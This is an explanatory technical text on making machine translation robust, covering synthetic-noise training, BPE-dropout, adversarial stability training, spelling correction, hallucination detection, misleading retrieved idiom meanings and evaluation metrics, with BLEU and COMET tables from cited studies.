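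One remedy is to create more training examples of rare kinds of input. Multilingual speakers often switch languages within a conversation, but training sentences are usually in a single language. Gowda joined sentences, including some in different Indian languages, and paired them with their joined English translations. Models trained on these examples translated mixed-language input better. Models trained only on joined pairs could also handle four joined sentences, but they became slightly worse at translating single sentences.

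Rare names and codes need a different approach because the right translation is often an exact copy. One of Gupta and colleagues' models turned the name "littlebits" into "littlement" after the tokeniser had split it into five pieces. Their system replaces web addresses, file names and numbers with a placeholder before translation and restores the originals afterwards. This protects the items from changes, but it lowered BLEU from 33.7 to 32.5. Gupta and colleagues suspect the score fell because very different items shared the same placeholder.

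A translation system can search its training corpus for a sentence similar to the one it is about to translate, then train briefly on that sentence and its translation. After this training, a model that had translated a German phrase as "History size" produced the correct "Clipboard history size". The overall BLEU score rose only from 33.5 to 34.1, because most test sentences had no close match in the corpus. The user has to wait for the extra training, and training on a poor match can make the translation worse.

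### Counterexamples to spurious cues

If a corpus nearly always describes doctors as men, a developer can add sentences about female doctors. Danielle Saunders and Bill Byrne reported in 2020 that briefly training a model further on a small, handmade set of gender-balanced sentences improved its accuracy on WinoMT. Such training can also make a model forget some of its general translation ability. They limited this loss by restricting how far important parameters could move, which preserved general quality but gave up some of the reduction in bias.

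Counterexamples can weaken a model's preference without giving the model the knowledge it needs to choose correctly, as Emelin and Sennrich found with pronouns such as the one in the trophy sentence. The method is therefore more promising when a model ignores a "she" in the source, because the pronoun already gives the gender, than when a sentence requires reasoning about sizes. Developers also have to know which cue to counter, which is hard for ambiguous words because two models that differ only in their random starting parameters can rely on different cues.

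### Training a model to tolerate misspellings

The most direct remedy for source noise is to add errors to the source sentences in the training data and leave their translations unchanged. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* left 60 per cent of the source words intact and deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters in the rest, with each type of error affecting 10 per cent of words. It tested the model on real misspellings, mostly from Wikipedia's edit histories. The table shows BLEU scores for German–English.

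| Misspelt words in the test | Clean training | Training with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

The model trained with errors lost 0.67 points on clean text and did better than the model trained without them only once about 2 per cent of words were misspelt. That is close to the estimated rate in English Reddit posts, so a developer shouldn't expect much benefit on those posts.

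The benefit of training on misspelled text depended on which kinds of errors it contained. On the test with the most misspellings, training with only letter replacements gave 11.99 BLEU, slightly worse than training on clean text, while training with only letter deletions gave 17.39. Leaving deletions out of the full mixture of errors lowered the score from 23.34 to 14.96. This may explain why earlier studies, which trained on replacements and swaps, found little benefit for real errors.

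Training on random letter errors doesn't teach a model that French speakers shorten "catholique" to "catho", which is one reason the method made no significant difference on Reddit text. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) used noise modelled on social media text and recovered part of the lost quality on the same Reddit collection. The errors in the training data evidently need to resemble those that users make.

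BPE-dropout makes models more tolerant of misspellings without training them on misspelled text. A standard tokeniser always splits a word the same way, so a model may never see the pieces of a common word separately. During training, BPE-dropout randomly skips some of the merges that build tokens from letters, usually with a probability of 0.1 (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019, *BPE-Dropout*). A word like "unrelated" might then appear whole, as "un", "rel" and "ated", or in other pieces. The model learns how these pieces relate to the whole word. When the trained model is used, the tokeniser splits words normally.

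The models were tested on text in which each word had a 10 per cent chance of a one-letter error. The two English–French rows show results for different amounts of training data.

| Training data | Standard, clean | Standard, misspelt | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.41 | 24.45 | 28.01 | 26.03 |
| German–English | 32.69 | 29.71 | 34.19 | 32.03 |
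| English–French, 4 million pairs | 33.38 | 30.30 | 33.85 | 32.13 |
| English–French, 16 million pairs | 34.37 | 31.23 | 34.82 | 32.94 |

With BPE-dropout, scores on misspelt text rose by 1.6 to 2.3 points, but some of that was a general improvement. Misspellings lowered the standard models' scores by about 3 points and the BPE-dropout models' scores by about 2. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that varying the subword splitting made models more robust to altered input.

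Varying how words are split during training hardly changes translation speed, but training can take much longer. When Provilkov and colleagues used the method on both languages with 4 million sentence pairs, the number of training batches rose from 100,000 to 600,000. With 16 million pairs, using it on both languages lowered BLEU on clean text from 34.37 to 33.66, so for large corpora they recommend using it only on the source side. The method also failed to reduce hallucination on unfamiliar text when Müller and colleagues applied it to a medical model.

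### Making a sentence and its altered copy look alike

Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, wanted translations to stay stable when a source word changes slightly. When they replaced one Chinese word per sentence with a synonym, about 70 per cent of the English translations changed. Their remedy, adversarial stability training, works as follows:

1. Make an altered copy x′ of the source sentence x, either by replacing about a fifth of its words or by adding small random numbers to all the word vectors.
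2. Train the model to produce the same human translation y from both versions.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the encoder's vectors which version it has received.
4. Train the encoder to make the discriminator fail, so that the vectors for the two versions become alike.

The training objective has a term for each goal:

J = L_true(x, y) + α L_inv(x, x′) + β L_noisy(x′, y)

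L_true and L_noisy are the usual translation losses for the original and the altered sentence. L_inv is the discriminator's loss, which the discriminator is trained to reduce and the encoder is trained to increase. The weights α and β were both 1.

The table shows BLEU for Chinese–English on the original sentences and after the researchers changed each sentence five times in one of three ways.

| Training | Original | Neighbouring words swapped | Words replaced | Words deleted |
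|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.38 | 32.96 | 21.03 | 28.65 |
| With replaced words | 43.57 | 36.16 | 30.42 | 31.77 |
| With noise in the vectors | 44.44 | 35.81 | 24.57 | 30.90 |

These are scores on the validation set, which Cheng and colleagues also used to choose their settings, but BLEU rose on separate test sets too. Most of the gain for the version with replaced words came from the extra training sentences. Training on them without the discriminator gave a BLEU score of 42.93, and adding the discriminator raised it to 43.57. Training was unstable, with BLEU falling by up to 7 points before it recovered. The researchers tested only recurrent networks, so the size of the benefit for transformers is uncertain.

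It is also questionable whether a model should learn to ignore replaced words. Cheng and colleagues meant to choose replacements with similar meanings, with a probability proportional to

exp(cos(e_w, e_w′))

where e_w and e_w′ are the vectors of the old and new words. The cosine is 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones, so even a perfect synonym is only about 2.7 times as likely as any one unrelated word. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, nearly all replacements would therefore be unrelated, if the program followed the printed formula. This teaches the model to guess what the sentence probably said before the change. That may help with a speech recogniser's mistakes, but it is the behaviour Parthasarathi and colleagues warned about, where a system replaces what someone wrote with something more likely.

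### Characters, bytes and pictures of text

A model could avoid fragile subword tokens by reading characters or bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A typo then changes only one or two items in the sequence. However, the model would be slower, because standard attention makes 25 times as many comparisons when a sequence is five times as long.

Reading words as characters isn't enough to make a model robust to misspellings. The model in the synthetic noise experiment built its word vectors from characters, but after training only on clean text, it fell from 34.20 to 12.49 BLEU on heavily misspelt text. Peters and Martins describe the evidence for such models as mixed. Representations that ignore the order of letters can cope with scrambled words, but they don't protect against real misspellings and can make "form" and "from" indistinguishable.

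Another approach turns the sentence into an image and has the network read overlapping slices of it. A misspelt word usually looks much like the correct one, so their vectors should be similar. Elizabeth Salesky, David Etter and Matt Post reported in 2021 that such a model scored 25.9 BLEU on German–English text with scrambled letters, compared with 1.9 for a subword model. But developers can't simply add this design to an existing LLM, so they would have to give up its pretraining or repeat it at great expense.

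### Correcting the source before translation

A spelling corrector can run before any translation system, including a commercial one that the developer can't retrain. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English text. One, JamSpell, is a small program that uses sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop. The other, a version of the language model mT5 with 1.2 billion parameters, is slower but uses more context.

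Correcting artificial typing errors helped weak translation models most. When at least half the words contained an error, correction with mT5 could raise the small OPUS model's English–French COMET score by more than 40 points. The gains were smaller for NLLB and TowerInstruct, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. On clean text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered them by more than half a point.

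Reddit posts gave a different result. The table shows COMET for English to French.

| Model | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three for each sentence | Further training on Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 | 79.37 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 | 80.85 |
| TowerInstruct | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 | Not tested |

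Both correctors lowered the score of every model by at least one point. Reddit posts contain few misspellings, and neither corrector had been trained on this kind of text, so they had many chances to change something that was already right. Correction by mT5 improved 29.2 per cent of TowerInstruct's translations and worsened 34.5 per cent.

The "best of the three" column shows what a perfect choice between correcting and not correcting would achieve. Peters and Martins made that choice by looking at the human translations, which a system in use doesn't have. Where further training on Reddit text was possible, it did better than this perfect choice.

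### Estimating quality and abstaining

A translation system could try to catch bad translations with a quality estimation model such as COMET-Kiwi, which predicts how good a translation is without a human reference. If the predicted quality is too low, the system can try another candidate, send the translation to a person to check, or show the user the original text instead.

Hallucinations may be easier to detect than subtle errors because they have so little to do with the source. In 2022, Nuno Guerreiro, Elena Voita and André Martins compared detectors on German–English translations. The best detector that needed no reference translation was the probability the model gave its own translation. David Dale and colleagues later found that comparing sentence vectors of the source and the translation worked better. This method can miss a wrong number or name, though, because the rest of the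 sentence still matches.

How useful a detector is depends on how common hallucinations are. If h is the share of translations that are hallucinations, r the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and f the share of other translations that it flags by mistake, the share of correct warnings is

r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

If a detector catches 90 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other translations, the share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. The rate implied by Wu and colleagues' collection was about 0.03 per cent, or 300 hallucinations in a million translations. At that rate, the detector would catch 270 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct. At a rate of 10 per cent, which dedicated models have exceeded in some low-resource directions, about 91 per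 cent would be correct. Asking people to review flagged translations therefore makes more sense for languages with little data than for English to Spanish. If the system instead withholds flagged translations in those languages, readers may be left with no translation at all.

### Retrieved context that may be wrong

An LLM translator can look up an unfamiliar idiom before translating it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Cracks*, tested what happens when the retrieved meaning is wrong. For the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon", for example, they gave models the correct meaning ("down the drain"), a literal translation ("to Kankkula's well"), an irrelevant meaning ("to Kankkula's house") or the opposite meaning ("to good use"). They used 200 examples in each of ten translation directions. Another LLM rated how well each translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3, and its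 ratings agreed closely with human ratings on samples from three language pairs.

Retrieving the correct meaning of an idiom raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 1.2 to 2.3, while retrieving the opposite meaning lowered it to 0.8. The model was also more certain of its wording for the idiom when given the opposite meaning, so a system that abstains when the model is uncertain could miss these errors.

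Sun and colleagues tried to make the model rely less on the meanings given in prompts. They trained it further on idioms paired with opposite meanings, using correct translations as targets. The table shows the ratings of its translations into English when the prompt gave an accurate (A) or opposite (O) meaning.

| Treatment | French, A | French, O | Japanese, A | Japanese, O | Hindi, A | Hindi, O |
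|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Training without retrieved meanings | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with opposite meanings | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Training with opposite and accurate meanings | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Confidence filter | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Training with opposite meanings made the model more resistant to them but less able to benefit from accurate ones. In French, the difference between giving the model an accurate meaning and an opposite one shrank from 1.8 points to 0.4. The model had apparently learned to rely less on retrieved text in general. Including accurate meanings in the training restored only part of the lost benefit.

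The confidence filter needs no training. It ignores the retrieved text at any token where that text makes the model less certain. But an accurate meaning can also make the model less certain if it was confident in a wrong translation, which may be why the filter did so badly with accurate meanings in Hindi.

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval goes wrong. If every retrieved meaning is either accurate or opposite, training pays off when the share of opposite ones exceeds

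loss with accurate meanings / (loss with accurate meanings + gain with opposite meanings)

For training with opposite meanings only, the table gives a threshold of 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.1), or about 21 per cent, for French, 50 per cent for Japanese and 44 per cent for Hindi. These figures are rough because the ratings are rounded and because a real search would return irrelevant results more often than exact opposites. A dictionary that is wrong about half the time is of little use, so for Japanese and Hindi it seems better to improve the retrieval than to train the model to rely on it less.

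### Targeted remedies or larger models

Peters and Martins found that newer models had become much more robust to spelling errors without any of these remedies. If that continues, developers could just wait for better models. Some recent evidence supports this. In Zhao and colleagues' 2025 tests, typing errors did much less damage to the largest Gemma model than to the smallest. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model scored 1.2 without retrieved meanings and one with twice as many parameters scored 1.6, so the larger model presumably knew more idioms.

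But the larger model still averaged only 0.8 when given the opposite meaning, the same as the smaller one. Letting a newer Qwen model reason before answering lowered its score with opposite meanings from 0.8 to 0.4. The contradiction appeared in some of its reasoning, but the translation still followed the wrong meaning. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, showed a similar pattern on three of the idiom collections. Size also made no consistent difference to how well the Qwen models handled typing errors.

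Some targeted changes still help modern models. *LiteToken* (2026) found that removing leftover fragments from the vocabulary made a Qwen model more robust to misspelt English, though on tasks other than translation. In the same year, Manna and colleagues found that training on instructions made a Llama-based model much better at following gendered pronouns.

The best approach depends largely on the system. For ordinary typing errors, switching to a strong LLM is probably more effective than adding noise to a small model's training. Many developers can't switch because their software has to run offline or no strong model covers their language. For them, BPE-dropout and synthetic noise are still worth trying. Users of the largest models generally can't change the training, so they have to check the input, the retrieved material and the output. None of these studies tested the strongest models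 of late 2026, which may resist misleading context better.

### Testing the failure a remedy targets

A remedy can work well and still barely raise the average score. Suppose one translation in 200 is a hallucination that scores 0, and a remedy replaces each of these with a translation that scores 80. The average rises by only 0.4 points, which a developer could easily mistake for chance. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when they added a program that deletes repeated words from translations. The number of repetitions fell from 29.3 to 17.3, but BLEU stayed at 33.7. In another experiment, they stopped the tokeniser from splitting unfamiliar fragments into single letters. BLEU was 30.75 before and 30.74 after, though a manual check showed that names were preserved better in translation.

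The average score can also rise when idiom translations get worse. When Sun and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model opposite meanings for the idioms instead of no meanings, its average COMET score rose from 65.3 to 66.4, while the rating for the idioms fell from 1.2 to 0.8. A developer who looked only at COMET would have concluded that the false meanings helped.

Gowda proposes MacroF1, a score that gives rare words more weight. For each distinct word, it combines the share of the model's uses that are correct with the share of the reference's uses that the model reproduces, then averages the results over all distinct words. A drug name therefore counts as much as "the", whereas frequent words dominate BLEU. Systems with nearly the same BLEU score differed clearly in MacroF1.

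Developers still need the average, since a test of opposite meanings alone would not have revealed that Sun and colleagues' training made the model worse with accurate ones. They also need test errors that differ from those used in training. Cheng and colleagues' model trained on replaced words had its largest advantage on sentences with replaced words, and a much smaller one when words were swapped or deleted. The synthetic noise experiment is more convincing here because its model was trained only on artificial errors and tested on real misspellings.
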